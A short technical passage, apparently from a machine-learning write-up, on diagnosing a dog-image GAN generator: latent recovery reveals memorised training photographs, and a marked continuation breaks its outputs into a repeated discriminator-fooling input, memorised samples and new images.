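Latent recovery almost misses the memorisation, which shows most clearly in the smallest errors. The search itself works, as it reconstructs 96% of the generator's own outputs. On 1,000 training and 1,000 held-out photographs, the median errors are 0.0310 and 0.0318, a gap of only 2.5%, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.4. But the search reconstructs 38 of the training photographs almost exactly, and only one of the held-out photographs.

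This generator has at least two separate faults. Sixty per cent of its outputs are the same fooling input, which exploits the saved discriminator. About 5% are memorised samples, which are unwanted but do not count as exploitation. The remaining 35% are new dog images with limited variety, and most of the duplicates among them do not resemble any training photograph.

If the saved discriminator had instead given the swirl a lower score than 99% of held-out photographs, the swirl would not count as exploitation, no matter how often the generator repeated it.
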